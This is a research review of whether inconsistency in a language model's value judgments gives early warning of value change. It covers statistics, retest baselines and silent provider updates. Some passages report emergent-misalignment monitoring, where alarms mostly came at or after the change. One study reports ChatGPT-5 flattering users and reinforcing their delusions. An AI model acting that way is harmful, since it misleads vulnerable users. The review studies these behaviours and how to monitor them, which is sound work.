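Disagreement across paraphrases would be related to variance over time if each wording behaved like an independent copy of the same process, with the same resting level and recovery rate but its own random pushes. The spread across many wordings at one moment would then equal the variance of any one wording over time, σ²/2λ, so slower recovery (a smaller λ) would increase paraphrase disagreement.

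A language model probably violates this assumption. A wording can have a lasting effect on the answer, so the resting levels differ. The pushes aren't independent either, since one training step changes parameters that the model uses for every wording. Let M be the variance of the resting levels across wordings, and let c be the share of the noise variance that all wordings have in common. The expected spread at one moment is then

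M + (1 − c)σ²/2λ.

Suppose M = 0.04 and c = 0.9. If slower recovery raises the variance over time from 0.01 to 0.04, the spread across wordings rises from 0.041 to 0.044. The variance has quadrupled, but the spread has risen by only 7%, which an evaluator would reasonably attribute to chance. Even if recovery does not slow, the spread can rise because M does, for instance when training affects some wordings before others. An evaluator using the theory would therefore have to follow each wording through many checkpoints and estimate its recovery rate directly.

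### A warning computed from training losses

*From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) applies early-warning theory to neural network training. The paper uses "phase transition" to mean an abrupt reorganisation of what a network has learned. Its measure uses losses, which are numbers that show how badly the network predicts particular examples.

The method records the loss on a fixed set of probe examples at regular intervals during training. It then computes a covariance matrix from a sliding window of the most recent recordings. This matrix shows how strongly the losses on each pair of examples rise and fall together, and its eigenvalues are the sizes of the separate patterns of joint fluctuation. The variance of the eigenvalues is the spectral heat capacity, and a rise in it is the warning.

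Suppose the losses on two probe examples each have variance v, and the correlation between them is r. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are v(1 + r) and v(1 − r), and the spectral heat capacity is v²r². It is zero when the losses are uncorrelated and 0.81v² when r = 0.9. The reasoning is that a new skill affects many examples at once, so their losses should start to move together before the network has learned enough for the average loss to fall. However, doubling v while r stays the same quadruples the measure, so noisier training could also raise it.

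*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) proves that a rise in spectral heat capacity precedes a transition, and describes the result as a warning of second-order transitions, in which the old state flattens gradually. Hennick and Corlouer tested the measure on simplified "deep linear" networks and on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly begins to get new ones right. They also tested it on the formation of induction heads, components that let a language model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, and on emergent misalignment. They report early detection in all four cases.

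It is unclear how early spectral heat capacity gives warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, objects that the paper gives no lead time, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with simpler measures. Its tests also used transitions whose timing the researchers already knew, which is a sensible first step but leaves out training runs without a transition. The choice of probe examples also matters, because losses on mathematics problems may not reflect a change in how a model judges euthanasia. Finally, the measure uses losses rather than value judgments, so a rise before a value change would not show that the model's answers had begun to contradict each other.

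Howe scored his own forecasts of when each of 30 small language models, differing only in their random starting point, would form an induction head. His predictor was an earlier component that attends to the previous word, and it gave a median lead of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

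He then tried to make his predictor fail by inventing a language in which attending to the previous word is useful in itself. In ten runs where he had made induction impossible, the predictor gave a false alarm every time. Requiring a partial change in behaviour as well removed these false alarms. Disagreement among value judgments might have the same weakness, since it could rise before every value change and also in many runs without one.

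Howe also gives a reason for caution about spectral measures in general. One that needed no labelled examples seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning in grokking networks, but in a confirmation test he had specified in advance, it gave false alarms and mostly detected his own interventions in training. His paper is a single-author preprint about one skill in very small models, and its best predictor relies on knowing which component forms first. Nobody has identified a comparable component for values. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports a median lead of zero steps for alarms about emergent misalignment. Of 24 alarms, 4 came before the change, 16 at the same checkpoint, and 4 after it.

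### The record in ecology

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) made the idea widely known. Scheffer and colleagues argued that lakes, climates, financial markets and the brain before an epileptic seizure may show similar signs near a threshold. An observer could then anticipate a change without understanding its mechanism, which also makes the idea attractive to someone who can question a language model but can't look inside it.

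The idea has worked in a lake experiment under favourable conditions, where the researchers knew what was driving the change and introduced it slowly. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2011) describes how they gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and compared it with a neighbouring lake. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

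Results from routine monitoring data have been less encouraging. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien et al., 2023) examined plankton records from lakes around the world. Few of the abrupt changes were critical transitions of the kind the theory describes, and most indicators predicted no better than chance.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026), a study of honey bees, separates three reasons a warning can fail. The system may be unable to undergo a transition that slowing should precede, an observer may be unable to detect the slowing in the available data, or detecting it may not help predict the outcome.

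In theory, bee colonies should show early warning signs before they collapse. In three mathematical models, a colony shrinks as the death rate of its foraging bees rises, and it collapses at a threshold where recovery should slow. In simulations, all the indicators became statistically significant with 10,000 days of data, more than 27 years, but a beekeeper rarely has even one year. The researchers concluded that reliable detection needs longer and denser records than practical monitoring usually provides.

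Temperature records from real hives showed the expected trends, but these trends did not distinguish well between colonies that later collapsed and those that survived. A simple fall in average temperature was a slightly better indicator, but still only a modest one. For AI models, the choice probability itself is a similarly simple alternative to the disagreement rate. Hive temperature is also an imperfect proxy for a colony's strength, as the disagreement rate may be for the stability of a model's values.

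Studies that look only at known collapses can make warning signs seem more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold, then picked out those that had crossed into another state by chance. Common indicators gave a higher rate of false positives in this group. Before a system escapes by chance, it must wander unusually far, usually for some time, and this wandering looks like slower recovery. The same bias would affect an evaluator who searched old test results for rising disagreement only after finding that a model's values had changed. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing models before the outcome is known and including those whose values stay the same.

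More cases also help. *Interpretable early warnings using machine learning in an online game-experiment* (2026) draws on thousands of transitions in r/place, a game in which millions of Reddit users drew pictures together and one picture could rapidly replace another. Its warning system combines several measures specific to the game, so it lacks some of the generality that made the original idea attractive.

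### Mood before depression

Psychology is closer to language model testing because its researchers ask people the same questions repeatedly. In one much-studied case, a man with a history of depression rated his mood ten times a day for almost eight months while reducing his antidepressants. He relapsed on about day 127 (*Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*). Earlier work, which *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* builds on, found critical slowing down before the relapse. Researchers return to this record partly because it contains a clear relapse, which is the kind of selection that Boettiger and Hastings warn about.

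A study with a comparison group gives a better idea of how useful such warnings are. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, Smit and Snippe (2023) followed formerly depressed patients who were coming off antidepressants and rated themselves five times a day for four months, which gave 21,180 observations. They detected a rise in restlessness in 68.3% of those whose depressive symptoms recurred, but also in 26.3% of the comparison group. The study tracked the level of restlessness, not its variance, so it didn't test critical slowing down. As with the bees, tracking an ordinary symptom gave some information about what would happen, though many of the warnings were false.

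Large fluctuations don't show which way a person will change. *A complex systems approach to the study of change in psychotherapy* reports that they have preceded both sudden improvements and sudden deteriorations during treatment for depression, but that too few studies exist for firm conclusions. Likewise, a rise in disagreement among an AI's answers could come before a harmful change in its values or before the change its trainers wanted. The WARN-D project is trying to build a warning system for depression using data from much larger groups, and its plan, *Building an Early Warning System for Depression*, says it remains to be seen which signals are predictive.

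### How often an alarm would be right

If 5% of updates change a model's values, and an alarm goes off before 80% of those updates and 10% of the others, only about 30% of the alarms will be correct.

In general, if b is the share of updates that change values, s the sensitivity (the share of those changes that the alarm catches) and f the false-alarm rate, the proportion of alarms that are right is

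bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

The table keeps the sensitivity at 80%.

| Share of updates that change values | Alarms that are right if f = 10% | Alarms that are right if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 45% |
| 5% | 30% | 81% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% |

An alarm that is right 30% of the time when it goes off is still somewhat useful, because it raises the estimated chance of a value change from 5% to 30%. If it doesn't go off, the chance falls to about 1%. An alarm could therefore justify testing the model's values more fully, but hardly withdrawing an update. An alarm as accurate as the restlessness measure would go off in 68.3% of cases with a change and 26.3% of cases without one. At the same 5% base rate, it would be right about 12% of the time when it went off.

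The false-alarm rate is therefore the number that matters most, and measuring it takes many uneventful cases. Howe's improved alarm never went off in 33 runs in which he had blocked the skill from forming, but an alarm with a true false-alarm rate of almost 9% would stay silent through all 33 about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 silent runs. A company that releases a dozen updates a year won't collect 300 uneventful ones soon, so it would probably have to create test cases by training many copies of a model on data that shouldn't change its values.

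Repeated testing makes the problem worse. An alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate, used on twelve harmless updates in a year, has a 72% chance of going off at least once if the errors are independent.

### When people give unstable answers

Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about what it means when people answer the same question differently on different occasions. The political scientist Philip Converse raised the problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides on political questions from one interview to the next. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, answers two years apart were about as weakly correlated as answers four years apart. If opinions had changed gradually, the correlation would have been weaker over the longer gap. Converse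 concluded that a minority held firm opinions on the question, while most people had no real attitude and answered as if at random.

Christopher Achen disagreed in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He attributed much of the instability to measurement error, since people with a settled view may still give different answers to a vague question. When he corrected for this error, the underlying attitudes were quite stable. The amount of error also depended little on respondents' education or political interest, which suggested to him that the questions were more at fault than the respondents.

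Both sides relied on having three rounds of interviews, because two can't separate unreliable answers from real change. If the correlation between answers in the first and second rounds is 0.40, perhaps nobody has changed and the answers are just unreliable, or perhaps they are more reliable and some people did change. David Heise (1969), in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation*, showed how a third round helps. Reliability here is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between respondents. Unreliability weakens every correlation between rounds by the same factor, but real change accumulates as the gap gets longer. If r₁₂, r₂₃ and r₁₃ are the correlations between the numbered rounds, then

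reliability = r₁₂r₂₃ / r₁₃.

Suppose r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both 0.40. If r₁₃ is also 0.40, the reliability is 0.40 and opinions haven't changed. If r₁₃ is 0.32, the reliability is 0.50, and the underlying opinions correlate at 0.80 from each round to the next. The method assumes that answers are equally reliable in every round, that errors in different rounds are unrelated, and that how a person's opinion changes after a round doesn't depend on opinions held before that round.

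Three survey rounds still don't settle the dispute between Converse and Achen. On a question that divides opinion evenly, the correlation between any two rounds is 0.40 if 40% of people have fixed opinions and the rest answer by coin toss. The correlation is also 0.40 if everyone has a fixed opinion but reports it correctly only 82% of the time. In both cases, 55% of people would give the same answer in all three rounds.

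The same formula can separate unreliability from real change across three versions of a language model, with test questions taking the place of survey respondents. An evaluator can also put one question to an unchanged model a hundred times in separate conversations, which interviewers can't do with people because people remember what they just said. A question on which the model has no settled answer would draw about 50 yeses, while one on which it leans towards yes but often errs would draw about 82. A switch from yes to no between two single tests is therefore little evidence of a value change if the model was equally likely to give either answer both times. A fall from 82 yeses to 50 is a real change in the model's choice probabilities, even though it doesn't yet favour no.

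## Repeated testing of unchanged and updated models

To interpret a rise in disagreement between a model's answers, an evaluator needs to know how often the model disagrees with itself when nothing has changed. Several recent studies measured this baseline, and others asked a model the same questions before and after an update.

### How often an unchanged model disagrees with itself

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* describes a test of 12 models on 50 clinical dilemmas. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable choices, such as continuing intensive care for a very premature baby or switching to comfort care. Every model answered every dilemma ten times at a temperature of 1. The median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas.

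Physicians disagreed much more. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of a panel of 25 made the same choice. The models were about as consistent on these divisive cases as on the others, so an evaluator can't assume that a hard question will produce unstable answers. But a model can change and still give ten identical answers. If the probability of its usual answer fell from 99% to 90%, all ten would still match about a third of the time.

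To test the effect of wording on three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), the researchers identified the phrases in each case that bore on a value, such as a patient's wish for a particular treatment. They generated ten paraphrases of each phrase at five levels of intensity, changing between 20% and 100% of the words, and left the rest of the case unchanged. They then measured how often a model's answer differed from its majority answer to the original case. The average rate stayed below 9% at every level, compared with 3% when the models got the original case again. The intensity of the rewording explained less than 0.3% of the variation. The rate rose sharply, to 23%, only when the researchers reversed the meaning of a phrase, so that the patient wanted the other treatment.

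The 3% baseline is probably slightly too low, because the same ten answers seem to have determined both the majority and the share that departed from it. If a model were evenly split on a case, about 34% of those ten answers would depart from their own majority, but 50% of new answers would, even with identical wording. Some of the gap between 3% and 9% may therefore not be due to wording. The reversal also left 77% of decisions unchanged, which suggests that a single phrase often doesn't decide the case. Rewording such a phrase would be unlikely to change the decision either, so rewording a whole question might have a larger effect.

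*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* found similar consistency in five models, each tested with step-by-step reasoning on and off. In all ten combinations, the model gave the same verdict on both paraphrases in at least nine of ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise rate, but the study's repeated answers are more informative because they cover 100 scenarios, each answered three times. Across models and modes, the verdict varied on 0 to 7 scenarios, and the ethical theory the model named as its reason varied on 4 to 22. Evaluators should therefore expect a higher baseline rate of contradictions between stated principles than between verdicts.

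Other studies repeated their questions after longer intervals or through other interfaces. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical moral prompts to Claude models after two to four weeks and to a GPT model after a few days. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked chatbots to score government decisions twice in a row. The oldest figures come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which twice asked each of two versions of GPT-3.5 the same 1,506 opinion-poll questions.

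The table gives these results as retest disagreement, the share of pairs of repeated answers that differ. In the clinical study, 3% of answers differed from the majority answer, so at most about 6% of pairs differ. In the study with three answers per scenario, answers varied in 7% of scenarios. Two of the three pairs differ in each of those scenarios, so about 5% of all pairs differ.

| Study | Model | Retest disagreement |
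|---|---|---|
| *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* | Average of three models | At most about 6% |
| *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* | Five models, two modes each | 0% to 5% |
| *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* | Claude models | 1.2% to 2.5% |
| *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* | A GPT model | 14.4% |
| Vasilyev (opposite signs only) | Claude models | Below 1% |
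| Vasilyev (opposite signs only) | Mistral | 2.3% |
| Vasilyev (opposite signs only) | Gemini | Almost 4% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 7.0% |

The questions differ too much to rank the models, but the range of rates shows that an evaluator needs a separate baseline for each model and set of questions. A rate of 7% would be unusually high for one model and unusually low for another.

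### Temperature, order and thinking mode

Some retest disagreement remains at a temperature of zero, although in theory that setting removes nearly all of it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* reports modest variation between repeats at zero. Vasilyev cites Atıl and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy could vary by up to 15% between runs at zero when they used models through providers' APIs. A different answer on retest therefore doesn't prove that the model has changed, even at zero.

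Raising the temperature doesn't necessarily hide differences in how sensitive models are to wording. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) tested mostly small, older models at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.3. At both temperatures, replies generally varied more in older models such as GPT-2 than in GPT-3.5. They call this variation "drift", although nothing in the experiment changes over time. They measured the distance between whole replies in a numerical representation of meaning, so the results reflect changes of tone as well as changes of verdict.

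Changing the order of the options between retests can raise disagreement even if the model hasn't changed. The clinical study randomised the order when the researchers built each case, so a habit of picking the first option wouldn't show up in repeated answers. Suppose a model's verdict depends entirely on option order in 14% of questions, about the rate that an earlier study found before corrective training, and is fixed in the rest. If the order stays constant, retest disagreement is zero. If the evaluator starts shuffling the options, half of all answer pairs will have different orders, and disagreement will rise to 7% with the same model.

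The order of the questions matters too. Vasilyev's chatbots scored long lists of items twice a day, in an order that changed each day but not between the day's two runs. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, on a scale from −5 to +5. He attributes most of this gap to the new order, because a day of news could hardly alter judgments of decisions made months or years earlier.

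Switching thinking mode changed 9% of majority verdicts for Qwen3.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Any effect on paraphrase disagreement was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude and DeepSeek went from no clashes to one, and the other three models didn't change. With thinking on, Claude averaged 33 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and Qwen averaged 2,639, so the setting isn't equivalent across models. An evaluator who changes it between two tests may mistake its effect for a change in values.

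### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose an answer counts as contradictory if it conflicts with the model's answer to a related question. The contradiction rate is 5% in the old version, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 8% in the new one. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, which is called 80% power. With rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed from each version is

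n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.08, the term in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211, and n is about 1,055.

Answers to paraphrases of one question aren't independent. A model that contradicts itself on one wording is more likely to do so on the next, so another paraphrase adds less information than a new question would. The required number of answers therefore grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of paraphrases per question and r is the correlation between answers to the same question. With six paraphrases, as in Kaplan's calibrated instrument, and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.5. The evaluator then needs about 2,640 answers from each version, which takes 440 questions.

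| Rise to detect | Independent answers per version | Answers with six paraphrases | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 8% | 1,055 | 2,640 | 440 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 1,080 | 180 |
| 5% to 15% | 140 | 340 | 57 |

With 50 questions, the size of the clinical test, the evaluator could reliably detect only a rise from 5% to about 16%. Asking both versions the same questions helps because differences in question difficulty partly cancel out. If the two versions' contradiction rates correlate at 0.5 across questions, about 220 questions are enough to detect the rise from 5% to 8%.

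Ignoring the correlation between paraphrases produces extra false alarms. In this example, the true random error is about 1.6 times what the evaluator calculates, so a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 21% of the time. The mistake seems to be common. Messing (2026), whom Kaplan cites, found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

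### Models followed over time

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of the 1,506 opinion questions in both months, but 27% of its answers changed. Asking the same version again changed only 2.8% of answers for one version and 7.0% for the other, so most of the changes between versions were more than noise. The study did not report whether the changed answers moved in a common political or moral direction.

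Retest disagreement in GPT-3.5 rose along with this change, from 2.8% in March to 7.0% in June. That rise is too large to be chance if the questions are independent. But the low March rate came before a large change, and there was no third version to show what followed the higher June rate. The temperature was 0.1, which suppresses most disagreement, so the March version could have been less settled than 2.8% suggests.

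Refusals can distort the contradiction rate. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the opinion questions in March and 22.1% in June, often replying that an AI has no personal opinions. An evaluator who dropped the refusals would measure contradictions on far fewer questions, probably the less sensitive ones. The rate could then fall just because the model had stopped answering the questions on which it used to contradict itself.

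Early tracking also showed that changes can come in steps. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT's results on language tasks and found that they changed notably from March to April and from June to July but were stable in between. These were accuracy scores, which don't measure values, but a test every six months would have missed the pattern.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger reversal. The researchers used another model, Kimi K2, to play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations. Graders scored harmful conduct, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and helpful conduct, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In early October 2025, the researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through its API and compared the results with the SpiralBench project's mid-August tests on the same 14 opening prompts. In August,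 ChatGPT-5's harmful conduct was roughly ten times as common as its helpful conduct. By October, the ratio had reversed, while ChatGPT-4o had hardly changed.

This is good evidence of a change in direction, but in how a model treats users, not in its value judgments. The comparison doesn't include a retest or paraphrase rate, and even if it did, two dates would be too few to test whether those rates give early warning.

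The clinical study compared two model versions, measuring both the consistency of their answers and the priorities behind them. In July 2026, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same 50 dilemmas that GPT-5.2 had answered in January. The majority recommendation changed in six cases. Based on the models' choices, the researchers estimated that the weight on patients' autonomy had risen from 6% to 12% and the weight on justice had fallen from 14% to 6%. The share of cases with near-perfect agreement rose from 80% to 92%, so some priorities shifted while the answers became, if anything, more consistent. With only 50 cases, the rise in consistency could be chance, and the study has no third version for testing whether inconsistency gives early warning of a shift in values.

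Vasilyev's study repeated its tests at the shortest intervals. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations from three providers to score 40 actions of recent US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. This produced 16,500 judgments and a daily measure of both noise and direction. Scores drifted slowly over the month. For every configuration except Mistral's, scores for presidential actions 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores one day apart.

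Even this small drift may not have been entirely gradual. Only five pairs of days in the study are 25 days apart, and for Claude Opus 5, two of those pairs include a day with unusual scores. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, its judgments moved towards neutral. At the higher of its two effort settings, the share of zero scores for presidential actions was 14% on those days, compared with 2.5% on other days before 22 September, when a newer model appeared. Opus 5 then returned to its usual scores for the rest of the month. Vasilyev found no documented cause.

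Mistral's scores changed lastingly on 27 September, when the provider moved his account to a new system. The average size of its scores for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. The difference between its two daily runs also fell, from 0.66 to 0.46. Part of that drop probably comes from the milder scores, because smaller scores tend to differ by less. Relative to the size of the scores, the difference fell only from 21% to 18%.

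Vasilyev has published these records, which allow a comparison between disagreement on one day and change on the next. But there were only three service changes in the month, so the comparison would be no more than a few case studies. Mistral's change also replaced one system with another, and noise in the old system should give no warning of that.

Naser (2026), cited by Kaplan, traced changes in moral values across the released versions of 14 models. Kaplan describes the study only as tracking values, and adds that none of the tracking studies he reviewed states the resolution of its measurements. Successive versions of a model are well suited to testing whether incoherence gives early warning of value instability, provided that each version has answered the same questions repeatedly or in several wordings.

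Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to that design in *The Moving Target*. They tested three successive generations of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five trustworthiness benchmarks, using three prompt templates for each. The average change between generations was well above what they would expect without any real change. An evaluator could also compare the spread between templates in one generation with the change to the next. However, the benchmarks cover trustworthiness in general, not value judgments.

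### Does disagreement in one version predict change in the next?

A lagged comparison would directly test the early-warning hypothesis on released models. For each version, the evaluator measures disagreement among the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, then measures how far the choice probabilities move between that version and the next. If disagreement is an early warning, versions with more of it should change more by the next release.

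An invented series shows how the pairing works.

| Version | Disagreement in this version | Average change in choice probabilities by the next version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3 points |
| 2 | 13% | 4 points |
| 3 | 7% | 15 points |
| 4 | 14% | not yet known |

The values change most between versions 3 and 4. The disagreement rate in version 3 was only 7%, so it gave no warning of this change. Disagreement is highest in version 4, so comparing each change with the disagreement rate of the version in which it appeared would show a strong relationship.

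Disagreement must also predict a model's next change better than its earlier changes do. Fan and colleagues tested three versions of each of four model families, which gives two changes per family. Only the second change in each family has an earlier one to compare it with, so only four of the eight changes can be used for this test.

Detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between disagreement and later change, with 80% power, takes about 85 updates. A single model updated every two months would need 14 years to produce them. Twenty models would need about nine months, although their updates wouldn't be fully independent if several of the models came from one company.

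An evaluator could get more data from a single update by checking whether questions with unstable answers in the old version were more likely to get different answers in the new one. The clinical study's rerun would allow this on a small scale, since it has ten answers per case from each version. This comparison could show which judgments are vulnerable to change in an update, but not whether unstable versions are more likely to change substantially.

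Comparing answers before and after an update would also produce a misleading positive result unless the evaluator corrected for noise. Suppose a model recommends surgery with a fixed probability of 0.6. Two sets of ten answers will have opposite majorities about 21% of the time. If the probability is 0.95, this almost never happens. Unstable cases will therefore seem to predict changes even when both sets come from the same model. Retesting the old version shows how many majority changes occur by chance, and only an excess over that number counts as evidence.

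Chen and colleagues, Kirgis and colleagues and Vasilyev don't include a lagged comparison among their main findings, and the clinical study doesn't report one for its rerun, though others may have published one. Vasilyev cites two longer series. Cen and colleagues (2025) queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season, and Nogueira and colleagues (2026) queried three chatbots weekly for 36 weeks. According to his summary, the first found both gradual drift and abrupt steps, while the second found a small shift to the right and more hedging, often when new versions appeared. Series of this length could support a lagged comparison if they also contain repeated or reworded questions.

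### Hidden updates and changed instructions

A lagged comparison depends on knowing which model produced each answer, but evaluators of commercial services often can't be sure. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that one component of a model's answering bias halved in seven weeks, although the recorded model identifier stayed the same and thinking was off. A related component was unchanged to three decimal places, so general noise is an unlikely explanation. The study couldn't identify what had changed in the service.

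*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a more extreme case. It used GPT-4o as an evaluator in an experiment on how an AI agent's preferences develop. In May 2026, an index of the coupling between them averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, with the same protocol and a model name with a fixed date, the index was exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. An update is possible, but a fault in the test, such as a failure to read the model's replies, could also produce eight exact zeros.

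A hidden update can make a rise in disagreement seem to come before a change in values when the two happened together. Suppose a provider replaces a model in mid-October but announces the new version in mid-November. A test on 1 November shows more disagreement, and a test on 1 December shows different values. If the evaluator attributes the November answers to the old version and didn't check the model's values that month, the disagreement will seem to have come first, even though both tests measured the new model.

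Gradual rollouts can produce the predicted warning pattern without any model becoming unstable. Suppose the old model answers "yes" to a question 95% of the time and the new one 5% of the time. Two answers from the same model will disagree 9.5% of the time. If the provider sends 10% of requests to the new model, the combined share of "yes" answers falls only to 86%, but disagreement rises to 24%. Disagreement reaches 50% when each model gets half the requests, then falls back to 9.5% once the new model has replaced the old. An outside evaluator would see disagreement rise well before the majority answer changed. This might be a useful warning that a provider is replacing a model, but it is not evidence that instability led to new values.

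Vasilyev's data contain a pattern that fits such switching. He asked Claude Sonnet 5 every day for its knowledge cutoff. It usually gave January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it gave August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the effects of the reforms lower. On 22 September it gave January again and its comments returned to their usual length. The series resembles flickering, but the simpler explanation, which Vasilyev also favours, is that the service was using a different model or configuration on some days.

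Providers can change a chatbot's answers without changing its parameters by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and is usually hidden from the user. An instruction to be balanced on political topics could move the probability of choosing one answer from 90% towards 50%, which would raise retest disagreement. An instruction to decline such questions would remove them from the count. Answers can also differ between interfaces. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the programming interface, although OpenAI's documentation describes the two as closely matched. An evaluator who changed interfaces between tests could easily mistake this difference for an update.

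*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* recommends repeating part of an earlier test before combining data from different dates. This can show that a service has changed, but not when or why. Evaluators have more control with open models because they can keep every version, use identical instructions and ask all versions the same questions on the same day.

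## Whether a fixed model's contradictions are noise or structure

An unchanged model may contradict itself because its answers are noisy around a single ranking of outcomes, or because it follows different rankings in different contexts. Averaging repeated answers will remove the noise and reveal a single ranking if there is one, but if the model has several, more answers will only help researchers measure the contradictions more precisely.

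### A single scale with noise

The best-known evidence for a single ranking comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed them in pairs to 18 open and 5 proprietary models. Each model had to choose the state it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers into choice probabilities.

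They then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome x has an average score μ_x and a variance σ_x², which shows how much its score fluctuates between answers. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ uses the normal distribution to turn a gap in scores into a probability. Two outcomes with the same average score give 50%, and a gap as large as the square root gives 84%. The fitted scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also more decisive.

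This decisiveness helps explain why the cycle rate is below 1% in the largest models, because firm choices rarely form cycles. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid impacts will often have widely different scores. The low rate is therefore good evidence that large models rank very different outcomes consistently, but weaker evidence that they rank similar outcomes consistently.

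Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a simpler setting. They asked twelve models to choose between investments described by an expected return and a measure of risk. The models' choices were transitive at or near the maximum possible rate. But moving an option on the menu, or adding a plainly worse third option, changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent.

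A model computes a score for every possible next token and then samples one at random. Buchanan and Foster show that this is exactly equivalent to adding noise to each score and picking the highest total, with the temperature setting the size of the noise. When a model answers in one token without reasoning first, this noise is the only source of randomness. It can make individual answers contradict each other, but it can't make the majority answers to three fixed questions form a cycle. A cycle that persists over many repetitions is therefore structure rather than noise, and it means that an option's score depends on the question in which it appears.

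### Testing for one noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the contradictions of seven open models were noise around a single ranking, and ruled this out in nearly every case. They gave each model four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks called for judgment: which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars. The other two had correct answers: which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The researchers gave every model all 1,225 pairs in each task under four wordings and in both orders, several times each.

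The test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Each triple of items is labeled A, B and C, from the item that wins most often overall to the one that wins least often. The deficit is the amount by which the probability of choosing A over C falls short of the larger of two other probabilities, A over B and B over C, or zero if it doesn't fall short. For example, if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9, but A beats C with probability 0.6, the deficit is 0.3. The researchers averaged the deficit over all triples.

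Sampling noise alone produces some deficit, so they estimated how much. They fitted a curve relating the probability of choosing one item over another to the difference between the items' overall win rates. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, with as many answers per pair as in the real data, and computed the deficit in each set. If the real deficit exceeded nearly all the simulated ones, they rejected a single noisy ranking as the explanation.

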